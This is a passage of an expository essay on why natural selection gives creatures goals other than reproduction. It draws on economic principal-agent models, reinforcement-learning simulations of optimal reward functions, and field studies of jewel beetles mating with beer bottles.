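People regularly want food for its own sake, not only as a means to having offspring. Economists have found this puzzling. They usually describe a rational person as having a utility function, which ranks outcomes, and as valuing everything else as a means to the outcomes that rank highest. Most people value money this way, for what it buys. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, so it might have produced people who wanted only offspring and valued food the way they value money. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask why it did not.

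Papineau answered that our ancestors could not work out how best to reproduce but could see how to get food. The economists give a similar answer, but their models also predict how strong each desire should be, which depends partly on how poorly people can judge a thing's value for themselves.

### The principal-agent model

In 1994 Ken Binmore suggested treating natural selection and the individual as what economists call a principal and an agent, like the owner and manager of a firm. The owner wants profit, but the manager knows more about the daily business, so the owner leaves many decisions to the manager and designs a contract that rewards profitable ones. In Binmore's version the principal, "Nature", chooses the individual's utility function to maximize fitness, and the individual then chooses actions to maximize utility.

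Nature here is a metaphor for selection among inherited likings. Unlike the owner of a firm, selection can shape what the agent wants but cannot communicate with the agent.

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, conclude that it is best for individuals to inherit their tastes and do the searching themselves. If people with a varied diet left more descendants over many generations, natural selection could produce an inherited taste for variety, even though no individual could easily measure the benefit. But the best places to look for each food change too fast for natural selection to build in knowledge of them, and a forager can see where they are.

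Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, points out that nobody has enough children to learn from experience which foods lead to offspring. People would have to learn this way under the simpler arrangement of wanting only offspring. Robson and Robalino give an example with two options. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, while option B yields two with probability 1/3 and one with probability 2/3. An individual who knows nothing about either tries each once, keeps whichever gave more offspring, and tosses a coin if they tie. A does better in the trial with probability 4/9 and ties with probability 4/9, so the individual settles on A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3 and on the worse option, B, with probability 1/3.

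An individual born with a liking for A always chooses it and has 5/3 offspring on average. The experimenter's choice yields an average of 14/9. The difference is about 7% per generation, so if the two types started out equally common, the type that liked A would be twice as common as the other after ten generations.

Robson compares such likings to the scores that Deep Blue gave to chess positions. A program that can look only a few moves ahead plays better with scores based on many complete games than with a score for checkmate alone. Computer simulations of foraging animals, which the next section discusses, produce a similar result.

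Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, also proves a more general result about individuals who choose repeatedly between gambles with unknown odds. They can do as well as possible with a simple rule of thumb and a utility function based on how fast each outcome produces expected offspring. Individuals who follow any other rule that does as well for all odds must choose as if they had the same utility function, so this function is an as-if goal.

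### When wanting only offspring is enough

Rayo and Robson model a single decision. The individual takes an action, *x*, such as eating a certain amount of some food. The resulting number of offspring, *y*, depends on *x* and on the state of the world, *σ*, which neither nature nor the individual observes directly. Nature's signal, *s*, is evidence about *σ* from conditions that stayed the same over evolutionary time, such as the value of fat as a source of energy. The individual's signal, *t*, is local evidence, such as how much other food is available. The best action depends on both signals.

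What Nature should do depends on whether the individual knows *s*, and on whether the utility function can change with *t*:

| | Utility can depend on *t* | Utility cannot depend on *t* |
|---|---|---|
| The individual knows *s* | Wanting only offspring works, and so does a built-in response to every signal | Wanting only offspring works |
| The individual does not know *s* | A built-in response to every signal works | Wanting only offspring generally fails |

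An individual who knows both signals can work out which action will produce the most offspring on average, so they need to want only offspring. Rayo and Robson think that people have never known that much. For example, people seem to like the smell of potential mates whose immune systems are compatible with their own, but nobody is born knowing that this compatibility matters for their children.

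If utility can depend on every detail of *t*, Nature can make the best action for each signal pleasant and all other actions worthless. The individual would then be an automaton with no use for beliefs. Human pleasures work a little like this, since a cold drink is pleasant when we are hot and a hot one when we are cold. But people also draw conclusions from evidence and change their plans, and a complete list of responses would be extremely long. Rayo and Robson therefore think the bottom right-hand case describes humans best.

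In that case, the choices of someone who wants only offspring depend on *t* alone. If fat had been more valuable to our ancestors, the best amount to eat would be larger, but a person with the same local evidence would still eat the same amount. For any given *t*, that amount can be right for at most one value of *s*. Apart from such coincidences, wanting only offspring is best only if the individual has all the information Nature has. Even then the individual will sometimes be wrong, because the two signals together do not reveal *σ* exactly, but no other utility function would do better.

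### The theorem

Rayo and Robson prove that a suitable utility function can solve this problem completely. They mainly assume that a higher value of either signal indicates a higher *σ*, and that a higher *σ* makes it worthwhile to do more of the action. Then, if an individual's utility is the number of offspring plus a suitable term that depends only on the action and *s*, the individual will always choose the action that is best given both signals, even if it knows only *t*.

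Finding the extra term starts with working out, for each amount of food, which *t* would make that amount the best one. An individual with that *t* who wanted only offspring would usually prefer to eat a little more or a little less. The extra term rewards or penalizes the next mouthful just enough to cancel this preference. The individual then stops at the right amount without learning *s*, because it likes or dislikes the food more than its beliefs about offspring would justify.

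In the simplest case, *y* = −(*x* − *σ*)². The best possible result is zero, and negative numbers measure how far the individual falls short of it. Each signal equals *σ* plus a random error, and neither side has any other evidence. The precision of a signal is one divided by the variance of its error. Writing *v*ₛ and *v*ₜ for the two variances, Nature's share of the total precision is

*λ* = (1/*v*ₛ) / (1/*v*ₛ + 1/*v*ₜ).

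The best action is the average of the two signals, weighted by precision:

*x*\* = *λs* + (1 − *λ*)*t*.

An individual who knows only *t* will choose this action if its utility is

*U* = *y* − [*λ*/(1 − *λ*)](*x* − *s*)².

The second part of this formula penalizes moving away from *s*. If Nature's signal is worthless, *λ* is zero and the individual wants only offspring. As Nature's signal becomes more precise, the penalty grows until the individual does little except follow *s*.

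### Bitter leaves

Suppose *x* is the number of leaves of a bitter plant that a person eats in a day. The leaves are nourishing but slightly poisonous. Nature's signal is 10 leaves, with a variance of 1, and the person's own evidence suggests 20, with a variance of 4. The precisions are 1 and 0.25, so the weight on nature's signal, *λ*, is 1/1.25 = 0.8. The best number is therefore 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12, whereas someone who wanted only offspring would eat the 20 leaves suggested by their own evidence.

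The utility function that produces the right choice is *U* = *y* − 4(*x* − 10)². At 12 leaves, the person still expects eating slightly more to increase *y* by 2 × (20 − 12) = 16 per leaf. But the displeasure, 4(*x* − 10)², also increases by 8 × (12 − 10) = 16 per leaf, so the person stops. This displeasure is useful in the ancestral environment. Over many such decisions, people who relied only on their own evidence would fall short by an average of 4, people who relied only on *s* by 1, and people with this utility function by 0.8.

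Now suppose that farmers have bred the poison out of the plant, and the right number is 20. The inherited utility function still includes the dislike that helped the person's ancestors, so the person eats only 12 and loses 8² = 64 in fitness. Someone who wanted only offspring would eat 20 and lose nothing.

Better information would not solve the problem, because the strength of the dislike was set when local evidence was poor. Someone certain that 20 leaves was the right number would still eat 12, and would eat 20 only if they believed the right number was 60. People make the opposite error with sugar, eating more than they know is good for them, like Papineau's chocolate eaters.

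In the old environment, the two signals would hardly ever have differed by 10, since the standard deviation of the difference is only about 2.2. Anyone who could compare them would suspect that something had changed. But the person experiences *s* only as a bad taste, not as a number they could compare with the other signal.

In this example the penalty is multiplied by *λ*/(1 − *λ*) = 4, the ratio of the two variances. This factor measures how much more precise Nature's signal is than the person's, not how much food matters. Rayo and Robson use this idea to explain why hikers on Baffin Island worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although the rivers are more dangerous in total. A strong inherited fear of polar bears does little harm because hikers rarely have a good reason to approach one. But they often have good reasons to cross a river, and they have to judge the local conditions.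 The central claim of a later version of the paper (Rayo and Robson, 2013) is that the strength of a preference depends on how ignorant people are of a thing's significance. Rayo and Robson also apply the model to falling fertility, which a later section discusses.

Copying other people can partly replace an inherited taste. Suppose a second person sees the first eat 12 leaves and has separate evidence that also suggests eating 20. The best choice given all three signals is about 13.3 leaves. By Rayo and Robson's formula, the second person will choose that amount if their utility is *y* − 5(*x* − 12)², which penalizes differences from the first person's choice and does not include *s*. The first person's choice already reflects *s*, so the second can benefit from Nature's signal without disliking bitterness. The more precise Nature's signal is, the more closely people should copy. Rayo and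 Robson connect this with experiments in which monkeys readily learned to fear snakes by watching other monkeys but were much harder to teach to fear flowers.

### Misjudgement and temptation

The individuals in Rayo and Robson's model reason perfectly from incomplete evidence. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) instead studies people who misread their evidence. The paper assumes that people must use one rule for turning all kinds of evidence into probabilities, because selection cannot build a separate rule for every situation. Making people like carrots a little more is much easier for selection than giving them knowledge of vitamin A.

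In their model, a person decides whether to eat something. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce and is worth 1 unit of utility. Selection can also attach a bonus or a penalty to eating itself. Suppose that a person who does not eat succeeds with probability 1/3, and that the chance of success after eating is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The person knows the chance of success after eating but not the chance without eating, which they guess at random between 0 and 1. With no bonus, the person succeeds half the time. The best bonus is 1/3, which raises the success rate to about 52.5%. Perfect knowledge would raise it to about 55.6%, so a liking for food partly makes up for not knowing how dangerous it is to go without.

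The bonus corrects the person's error when the decision is close, which may differ from their average error. Suppose people usually think a food will raise their chance of success by 0.6 when it will really raise it by 0.4, but when they think the food will make no difference, it would really raise their chance by 0.1. A small bonus for eating the food still helps them, even though they usually overrate it, because the bonus changes their behaviour only in the close cases, where they should eat. If people's estimates contain almost no information, the best bonus can be very large. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why we cannot go more than a few seconds without blinking, since we are unlikely to have reliable evidence that not blinking is a good idea.

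Korb and Brumley (2015) agree in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?* that utility fills gaps in people's predictions, but they accuse these economists of concluding that the pleasure of an act is unrelated to its value for fitness. That conclusion would not follow, because if people underrate acts in proportion to their value, the most valuable acts need the most added pleasure. The accusation is unfair to Samuelson and Swinkels, who state that choices with a large expected value will tend to have a large utility. It fits Rayo and Robson's later version better, though even there people could be most ignorant about the things that matter most, in which case pleasure would still go with fitness.

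Samuelson and Swinkels also explain why most people find it harder to resist a steak on the table than to decide not to go out and get one. In the past, hunters could often tell whether a hunt was too dangerous. It was harder to judge whether to pass up a steak that was already there, because a famine could follow many years of plenty. Selection should therefore let people's beliefs influence hunting more than eating. A stronger liking for steak would not achieve this, because it would also send people on hunts they rightly thought too dangerous.

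In one numerical example, the best bonus is 1/8 for a steak that the person still has to hunt and 3/8 for a steak on the table, but the pleasure of eating has to be the same for both. Selection can solve this problem by setting that pleasure at 1/8 and adding a displeasure of 1/4 for leaving a visible steak uneaten. Only the pleasure affects the decision when no steak is in sight, and the two add up to 3/8 when there is one.

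A person with this utility function would rather not have cashews on the table before dinner but, if they are there, would rather eat them than look at them without eating. A dieter may therefore avoid a steakhouse even when certain of keeping to the diet. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that such conflicts would have been useful in the environment where our tastes evolved, so they are not simply the result of a mismatch between those tastes and modern life. The conflicts make goals harder to infer from behaviour, because a person who puts the cashews away and a person who eats them may have the same utility function and beliefs, and differ only in what they can see.

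How people learn from their mistakes matters too. Many people fear snakes even when told that a swamp has none, but few fear mushrooms. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine a snake-infested swamp where each trip carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite, and a poisonous mushroom that kills 2 in 1,000 people who eat it and makes the rest sick. The mushroom is more dangerous each time. But people who get sick stop eating it, while someone who wrongly believes that the swamp is safe gets no warning before a fatal bite and has a 63% chance of dying within 1,000 trips. Selection should therefore make people especially afraid of dangers that they could underestimate until it was too late.

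Samuelson and Swinkels conclude that a rational person should treat a strong urge as evidence. A pregnant woman's cravings may reflect what was good for babies in the past, even if she does not know why. The urge to put on 20 pounds before winter is a poor guide for someone with a full fridge, because the risk of starving has fallen. In the bitter leaves example, a person who understands where the taste came from can use it to estimate *s* and then ask whether *s* still applies.

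### What the model leaves open

All of these results assume that selection produced the best utility function available, which is not guaranteed in general, as Birch's work on maximization shows. Rayo and Robson do not model the evolutionary process. Samuelson and Swinkels partly defend the assumption by arguing that selection could reach the right bonus in small steps, such as making people like steak a little more. This is plausible for a single taste, but it is less clear that selection could adjust many tastes at once in an environment that kept changing.

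In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen objects that Robson gives no evidence that our ancestors faced problems like these gambles, or that they ever competed with automata. Robson argues, among other things, that a creature with a utility function needs less information built in. To choose between any two of 100 foods, it needs only 100 utilities, while an automaton would need 4,950 separate instructions, one for each pair. Vromen sees no reason to assume that an automaton would need an instruction for each pair. Vromen also argues that Robson's rule of thumb requires people to keep a running total of past results, so it presupposes much of the intelligence that supposedly evolved later.

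These objections weaken the historical story more than the case against wanting only offspring. That case depends on individuals having too little information, whether or not automata ever existed. Vromen's alternative is a more serious challenge to the model. Evolutionary psychologists think that people have many specialized mechanisms, for finding food, choosing mates, avoiding predators and so on, and that each switches on in suitable circumstances. If a mechanism can produce a new desire, people may not have a single fixed utility function for selection to have shaped.

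Even if they do, the model does not determine which one. Rayo and Robson point out that their solution is not unique, because the number of offspring depends on the action and the state, so utility could be written in terms of those two alone. In the leaf example, someone whose utility is −(*x* − 8 − 0.2*σ*)² will eat the same number of leaves as someone whose utility is *y* − 4(*x* − 10)², if they hold the same beliefs about *σ*. The first person wants to eat a number of leaves that suits the conditions and does not care about offspring, while the second wants offspring and dislikes bitterness. Selection could not favour one over the other as long as eating leaves was their only way to affect how many offspring they had. If a new way of having children appeared that had nothing to do with leaves, only the second person would have a reason to use it.

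We also can't tell from the model whether people want food, fat, sweetness or a full stomach, since *x* could stand for any of them. Rayo and Robson list food, prestige, temperature, a view and sex as things that people want for their own sake, but they take this list from an earlier writer and do not derive it. Evidence from the brain may help. Robson and Robalino describe an experiment in which two monkeys chose between gambles for juice and guaranteed amounts of it. The experimenters worked out each monkey's utility function from its choices, and the firing of its dopamine neurons in response to unexpected juice closely matched this function. This suggests that the monkeys' brains represent the value of juice, but it doesn't show whether they value it for its sweetness, its energy or its water. Robson and Robalino also cite a study which found that eating released opioids, chemicals associated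 with pleasure, in people's brains whether or not the meal was tasty, so part of the reward for eating may not depend on taste.

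## Simulated animals: which inner reward produces the most fitness

In a computer simulation, unlike in the experiment with the monkeys, we know what an animal values because a programmer specifies it, along with what counts as fitness. The programmer can give the same animal thousands of different goals, one at a time, and see which leads to the most fitness.

Most of these simulations use reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, such as being hungry in a certain place. It takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a number, the reward, from its reward function. It also estimates how much long-run reward each action in each state will bring, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. After each action, it moves its estimate for that action slightly towards the sum of the reward it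 just received and, typically, 0.99 times its highest estimate for the new state. A reward therefore affects the estimate for the step just before it first and then, on later visits, the estimates for earlier steps. The reward function corresponds to an animal's inborn likes and dislikes, and the estimates correspond to what the animal learns to like because it leads to things it was born liking.

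### The best reward for a given learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined the best reward function for such an agent. The definition needs a learner, a set of environments it might be born into, a list of possible reward functions, and a fitness function that scores a whole life. If *h* is the history of one life and *F*(*h*) is its fitness, the optimal reward function is

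*r*\* = the *r* that gives the highest average *F*(*h*),

where the average covers the environments, weighted by how likely they are, and the chance events in each life. The agent learns to increase its reward and never sees *F*.

The list must include a fitness-based reward function, which rewards exactly the events that add to fitness. If fitness were the number of children, for instance, this function could give 1 for a birth and 0 for everything else, as Singh, Lewis and colleagues explain in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. The optimal reward function is by definition the best on the list, so it cannot do worse than this one. The experiments test whether another function can do better.

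### Hunger and thirst on a grid

In the first experiment, the agent lives on a 6-by-6 grid, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps in them. One randomly chosen corner always has food and another always has water. The agent can move, eat or drink. Eating removes its hunger for one step. Drinking removes its thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 at each step, so a drink lasts about ten steps. The agent gains one unit of fitness for every step on which it is not hungry. Drinking adds no fitness directly, but the agent cannot eat while it is thirsty.

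Singh and colleagues used reward functions that depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. They tried 3,240 of them, with values between −1 and 1, in lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Many of the reward functions produced more fitness than the best fitness-based one, which depended only on hunger. All the functions that did better penalized thirst by giving a hungry agent less reward when it was also thirsty. The penalty in the best function was 0.04 (the difference between −0.01 and −0.05), and only a narrow range of penalties around this value beat the fitness-based reward.

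An agent without the penalty can still learn to drink, because drinking allows it to eat. But it eats several steps after it drinks, so the meal's value has to spread back through the estimates for all the squares in between. The penalty makes drinking worthwhile immediately.

Too large a penalty for thirst keeps the agent near the water. Suppose the food is six steps from the water and each meal adds 0.5 to the agent's reward. An agent that reaches the food before it gets thirsty can eat about ten times, for a total of 5, and then has to walk back thirsty. A penalty of 0.04 per thirsty step subtracts 0.24 during the walk back, but a penalty of 1 subtracts 6, which is more than the meals added, so the agent gets more reward by staying near the water and hardly ever eating. In the experiment, agents with some of the other reward functions were thirsty far less often than those with the best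 one, but they did not eat often enough.

The most obvious reward function, a positive number for not being hungry and zero for everything else, did very poorly, probably because the agents explored too little. Their estimates of each action's value all start near zero. If the reward for being hungry is slightly negative, every action a hungry agent tries soon looks worse than the actions it hasn't tried, so it tries those too. If the reward is zero, the agent explores less. The small negative numbers in the top row of the table therefore help the agent learn, as well as making it prefer food and water.

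Some numbers in the table do not reflect anything useful to the agent. For example, an agent that is not hungry receives twice as much reward if it is thirsty. It can only be in that state if thirst happens to return just after a meal, and it can only bring this about by eating. The extra reward therefore has much the same effect as a slightly higher reward for food, although it looks like a liking for thirst.

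The reward function captures the fact that an agent has to drink in order to eat, which is true in every one of these worlds. Each agent then learns where the food and water are in its own world. Robson and Robalino recommended the same split, with tastes inherited and search left to the individual.

### Opening empty boxes

The second experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes, again in randomly chosen corners. When the agent opened a closed box, the box stayed half open for one step, and the agent had to eat the prey inside during that step or it escaped. At each step, an open box had a 0.1 probability of closing. In one version, the boxes contained no prey for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did in that time could add to its fitness.

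Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one for this version gave an agent that had just eaten a reward of 0.5 if both boxes were open and 0.3 if one was. A hungry agent received −0.01 if one of the boxes was half open and −0.05 otherwise. This 0.04 difference led agents to learn to open the boxes while the boxes were still empty, so they began eating at nearly their full rate when the prey appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward only began to learn that boxes led to food once the prey appeared.

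Agents with the best reward ran back and forth between the boxes, while those with the fitness-based reward mostly waited by one box for it to close. Running is better because a box takes ten steps on average to close, and reaching the other box usually takes fewer. Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time, but they often opened a box without stopping to eat.

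Psychologists call behaviour intrinsically motivated when an animal does it for its own sake. In 1950 Harry Harlow described rhesus monkeys that worked on mechanical puzzles for hours without any reward. Clark Hull's drive theory, then influential, traced all motivation to bodily needs such as hunger, either directly or through learning. By this theory, the monkeys must have learned that handling objects led to something like food. Singh and colleagues review the evidence against this. Children start exploring very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn such a connection. Exploration also keeps its appeal when no food follows, whereas a signal that an animal has learned to associate with food loses its appeal once the food stops.

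The boxes experiment shows how selection could directly build in a liking for exploration. Singh and colleagues conclude that hunger and curiosity differ only in degree. Eating is more directly connected to reproductive success than playing is, but neither is reproductive success itself.

But the agents' curiosity was very narrow. Their reward function favoured half-open boxes rather than new things in general, so they would have had no reason to explore a world without boxes. Someone who watched only the first half of their lives would see them opening empty boxes and could not tell that food would give them far more reward.

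### Making up for a learner's limits

Singh and colleagues point out that a simple fitness-based reward would lead an agent to maximize fitness if the agent lived long enough in an unchanging world and used a learning method that was certain to find the best behaviour eventually. But fitness depends on the agent's whole life, including the time it spends learning.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied one such limit, how far ahead the agent can plan. A simulated bird looks for a worm at the ends of three short corridors, and whenever it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird can see the worm but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, and it may need to plan eight steps to reach and eat it. Its reward combines one part for eating with another for doing something it has not done recently in the same place.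 Sorg and colleagues looked for the best mixture at each planning depth.

A bird that does not plan at all moves at random, whatever its reward. A bird that plans eight or more steps ahead does as well as possible with a reward for worms alone. Between these extremes, a reward for novelty helps greatly because it makes the bird search systematically when it cannot plan all the way to the worm. In some cases it helped at least as much as planning two more steps ahead. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limits needs no goal other than its designer's, much as Rayo and Robson found that individuals who have all of Nature's information need only want offspring.

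In another version, the bird has limits that last for life. It can see the worm only when it is on the same square, and it does not keep track of which corridors it has just checked. In Singh and colleagues' test of this version, a bird rewarded only for worms ate about one worm over 10,000 steps, because it kept expecting worms where it had found them before. A bird that moved at random ate about 60, and a bird with the best mixture of rewards ate about 409. Under this mixture, an action that the bird had last taken ten steps earlier gave about six times as much reward as a worm, although the bird's fitness depended only on worms.

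Computer scientists often use shaping rewards, which speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best in the long run. The penalty for thirst could be seen as a shaping reward, since a perfect learner would find out about drinking anyway. The reward for novelty does more than speed up learning, because this bird needs to keep exploring all its life. It only partly makes up for the bird's limited memory. In runs of 200,000 steps, Sorg and colleagues found that a bird with this reward ate about 65% as many worms as one that remembered which corridors it had checked.

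Sorg and colleagues also tested agents with a different limitation, which needed a different reward. Their world had a dark room two squares long, and the agent could not tell one square from the other. Agents rewarded only for worms kept entering the room and coming out on the side they had entered. The best reward function strongly penalized places where the agent's predictions were often wrong, so the agent took the longer route around the room. It ate worms at 99% of the rate of the best agent that avoided the room, while agents rewarded only for worms reached 15%. In a second world, where a giant fan blew agents away from the worm, the same reward function worked almost as well as one designed for that world.

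These rewards can also mislead an agent. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell mention agents that fixate on noisy television screens, which always show something new.

### Rewards that evolve through birth and death

Singh and colleagues scored every reward function from outside the simulated world. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, had already let goals evolve without this outside scoring. In their model, as Mitchell and Forrest (1993) describe it in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, agents move around a grid that contains food, predators and hiding places. Each agent inherits two small neural networks. One stays fixed for life and scores how good the agent's current state is. The other chooses actions, and the agent adjusts it to reach states with higher scores. Agents reproduce, with mutations, if they collect enough energy, and die if they starve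 or meet a predator.

Populations that both learned and evolved took the longest to die out. Those that only learned lasted almost as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner. In early generations, the genes for scoring nearness to food stayed much the same across the population, while the genes for inborn movements varied. Later the pattern reversed. Ackley and Littman argue that agents at first had to learn to approach food, which required them to value it. Once agents approached food from birth, valuing it mattered less.

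Mitchell and Forrest warn that nobody had fully analysed this effect. If the explanation is right, a represented goal can fade after it has helped a behaviour evolve. The later agents still had food as an as-if goal, but a researcher who looked inside them might have found no consistent liking for it.

Kanagawa and Doya ran a similar simulation in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), with more than a hundred agents at a time. Each agent inherits two numbers, which set its rewards for eating and for exerting itself. These numbers start near zero and change by mutation. The agent learns everything else from scratch. Eating adds energy and moving uses it. Agents with more energy are more likely to reproduce and less likely to die.

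After 300 to 400 generations, the reward for food was positive in almost all agents in all five runs. The reward for exertion differed between runs, even though the rules of life and death were the same. It was slightly negative in three runs, which makes sense because moving uses energy, but strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a positive reward gets newborns moving before they have found any food, although it makes experienced foragers waste energy.

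The food supply also affected which rewards evolved. In a smaller arena, where food was denser, agents lived about 19 times as long on average but evolved only a weak liking for food and no consistent attitude to exertion. Food was so easy to get that seeking it probably made little difference. When the food moved from corner to corner, the reward for exertion became mostly negative in all five runs.

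*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) points out that the best reward for one agent also depends on how the others behave, so it keeps changing as they evolve. The researchers instead gave each agent a fixed reward for the survival and reproduction of its genes, including copies in relatives. In two simple worlds, these agents became better at surviving and spreading their genes than agents from a leading evolutionary algorithm. The fixed reward is close to the kind of goal that Tooby and Cosmides thought no computational system could have. However, Abrantes and colleagues note that such a reward is possible only in a simulation, because it comes from outside the agent.

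### What the designers let agents value

The designers of these simulations decided what the reward could depend on, so the experiments compare only a short list of goals. In the first grid experiment, the reward could depend only on hunger and thirst. Kanagawa and Doya allowed only food and exertion, and Sorg and colleagues gave the bird a reward for novelty because they expected it to help. We cannot learn from these experiments whether selection would favour a liking for sweetness, energy or a full stomach, because the simulated food has no taste apart from its benefits.

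The designers also chose to measure fitness on the grid by how much the agent ate, so the fitness-based reward was just a reward for eating. Singh and colleagues say they could just as well have counted births. Food would then have been a means to fitness, as water was.

Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, point out that Ackley and Littman's scoring network received the agent's health and energy as inputs, which made its task fairly easy. They built worlds without such clues. In one, the state is a string of four binary digits, and each action flips one digit. The agent gains fitness when exactly two digits are 1 and loses it when three or four are. In some simulations, agents still evolved fairly accurate ways of scoring states. The scores were also systematically distorted, often in ways that improved behaviour, for example by making important features of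 the world easier to learn. A goal that evolved to track fitness may therefore guide behaviour better if it tracks fitness imperfectly.

Some researchers look for rewards that would work in any environment. One is empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it observes next. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that an agent with such a reward might stay in a small area from which it can reach many different states.

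### Bodily limits and misleading signals

According to homeostatic theories, an animal has to keep bodily variables such as temperature and water content within certain limits, and it finds whatever moves them back towards a set point rewarding. This fits thirst well but the boxes less well, because opening an empty box does not restore anything in the body. Hull's drive theory had the same problem with Harlow's monkeys. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) add that homeostatic theories still rely on evolution to explain the set points.

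Hamidi and Deacon also doubt that an animal's drives always add up to a single reward. They think a drive works more like a requirement to satisfy than a quantity to maximize, because going too far beyond a bodily limit is fatal. Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible while keeping its average risk of death to at most 1% a day. Foraging for a day brings in 10 units of food with a 2% risk of death, while staying in the burrow brings in nothing and is safe. The animal should forage on half of the days. If its reward were food minus some multiple of risk, it would do best to forage every day or never, unless the two options were exactly equal, in which case any mixture would be equally good. A reward that also depended on what the animal did the day before could make it alternate, but would describe the habit of alternating rather than the limit on risk that explains it.

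de Font-Reaulx (2026), in a talk called *Evidentialism about Reward*, questions whether an animal's reward signals are its goal at all. The signals teach the agent, and in standard reinforcement learning they are also what it tries to maximize. de Font-Reaulx thinks that these roles come apart in natural agents. Just as the light on the retina is evidence of how far away an object is, a reward signal is evidence of how valuable something is, and the mind aims at the value and not the signal. Someone who wants a doughnut and then reads that it contains 600 calories may want it less, although it would taste the same.

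On this view, the reward function that selection builds is closer to a source of evidence than to a goal, much as Samuelson and Swinkels advised people to treat their urges. The distinction does not apply to the simulated agents here, because their estimates predict only reward. De Font-Reaulx does not specify what in the world, if anything, the value consists of, so the account leaves open whether it is health, survival or offspring. The account does imply that a creature can be wrong about what it values. If a creature values healthy eating but its only signal is the taste of sugar, more experience of sugar will not correct the mistake.

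## Beetles that mate with bottles: behaviour after the environment changes

The simulated animals mostly lived in the kind of world that had shaped their rewards, but many wild animals now live among things their ancestors never met. These mismatches help us work out an animal's goal, because goals that used to lead to the same behaviour may now lead to different behaviour.

In September 1981 the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz were looking for insects near Dongara, in Western Australia, when they found a male jewel beetle trying to mate with an empty beer bottle. Crew writes in *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* that males of this kind fly a metre or two above the ground in search of females, which are larger, golden brown and flightless. The bottle was a "stubby", a squat brown bottle with small bumps near its base. Males were mounting two of the three other stubbies nearby.

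In *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983), Gwynne and Rentz report putting four stubbies on open ground where passing males could see them. Within 30 minutes two of the bottles had attracted beetles, and a total of six males mounted the stubbies, according to WGBH's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013), which quotes the paper. No male left until the biologists removed it. One male they found on a bottle kept holding on while ants bit its genitals. Beer did not attract the males, since the bottles were dry and the males did not gather at the open end.

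Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the males responded to the colour of the glass and to light reflected from the bumps, which resemble the dimples on a female's wing cases. Scientific American's *The beetle and the beer bottle, a tragic love story* reports that wine bottles of a different brown attracted no beetles. But a wine bottle also differs from a stubby in shape, so this comparison does not show which feature mattered. To test the bumps, we would need two stubbies of the same brown glass, one of them smooth. Brown may not be necessary. Mitchell (2016), in *Fluoro orange the new red light symbol for randy beetles*, reports that rangers putting up road signs in Kalbarri National Park saw dozens of male jewel beetles trying to mate with fluorescent orange safety equipment.

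Franklin, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Beetle gloss is a cue of conspecifics, but only in sunny conditions*, tested the effect of gloss separately from colour in another Australian jewel beetle. They hung pairs of blue traps near flowering eucalyptus trees, one with glossy varnish and one with matt, and swapped their positions between sampling periods. In sunshine, a glossy trap had a 51% chance of catching at least one male, compared with 14% for a matt trap. Under cloud, when gloss hardly shows, they detected no difference. Total catches in sunshine were close, at 62 beetles for the glossy traps and 54 for the matt ones, so the glossy traps' advantage was in how often they caught anything.

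The researchers also stuck painted resin beetles to the trees. Glossy replicas attracted an average of 1.3 beetles in ten minutes and matt ones 0.6, but gloss had no detectable effect on whether beetles tried to mate once they arrived. These males apparently use gloss to find a possible mate and something else to decide whether to mount it. Franklin and colleagues think gloss probably drew the other species to beer bottles too. If so, "mate with something large, brown and dimpled" may combine two cues that males use at different stages.

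### Separating the candidate goals

Before there were bottles, a male that aimed to mate with females would have behaved just like one that aimed to mate with large, brown, dimpled things. We can tell them apart only in situations where the two aims recommend different acts:

| What the male meets | Aim: mate with a female | Aim: mate with something large, brown and dimpled |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary female | Mounts | Mounts |
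| A stubby | Flies on | Mounts |
| A female painted matt green | Mounts | Flies on |

Watching more ordinary matings will not help us choose between the columns, because the female and the cue appear together. The stubby presents the cue without a female, and painting a female green would show whether males still respond to her when the cue is gone. Both tests are worth doing because any one of several cues may be enough to attract a male. He might mount brown glass on sight but also find a green female by her scent, in which case neither column would describe him.

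Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, ran a more thorough test of this kind. Mayflies normally lay their eggs on water, but near a mountain creek outside Budapest, females were also laying packets of 6,000 to 9,000 eggs on a dry road, where the eggs die. The road might have attracted them because it was dark, shiny or warm. Like water, it also reflects horizontally polarized light, in which the waves vibrate mostly from side to side.

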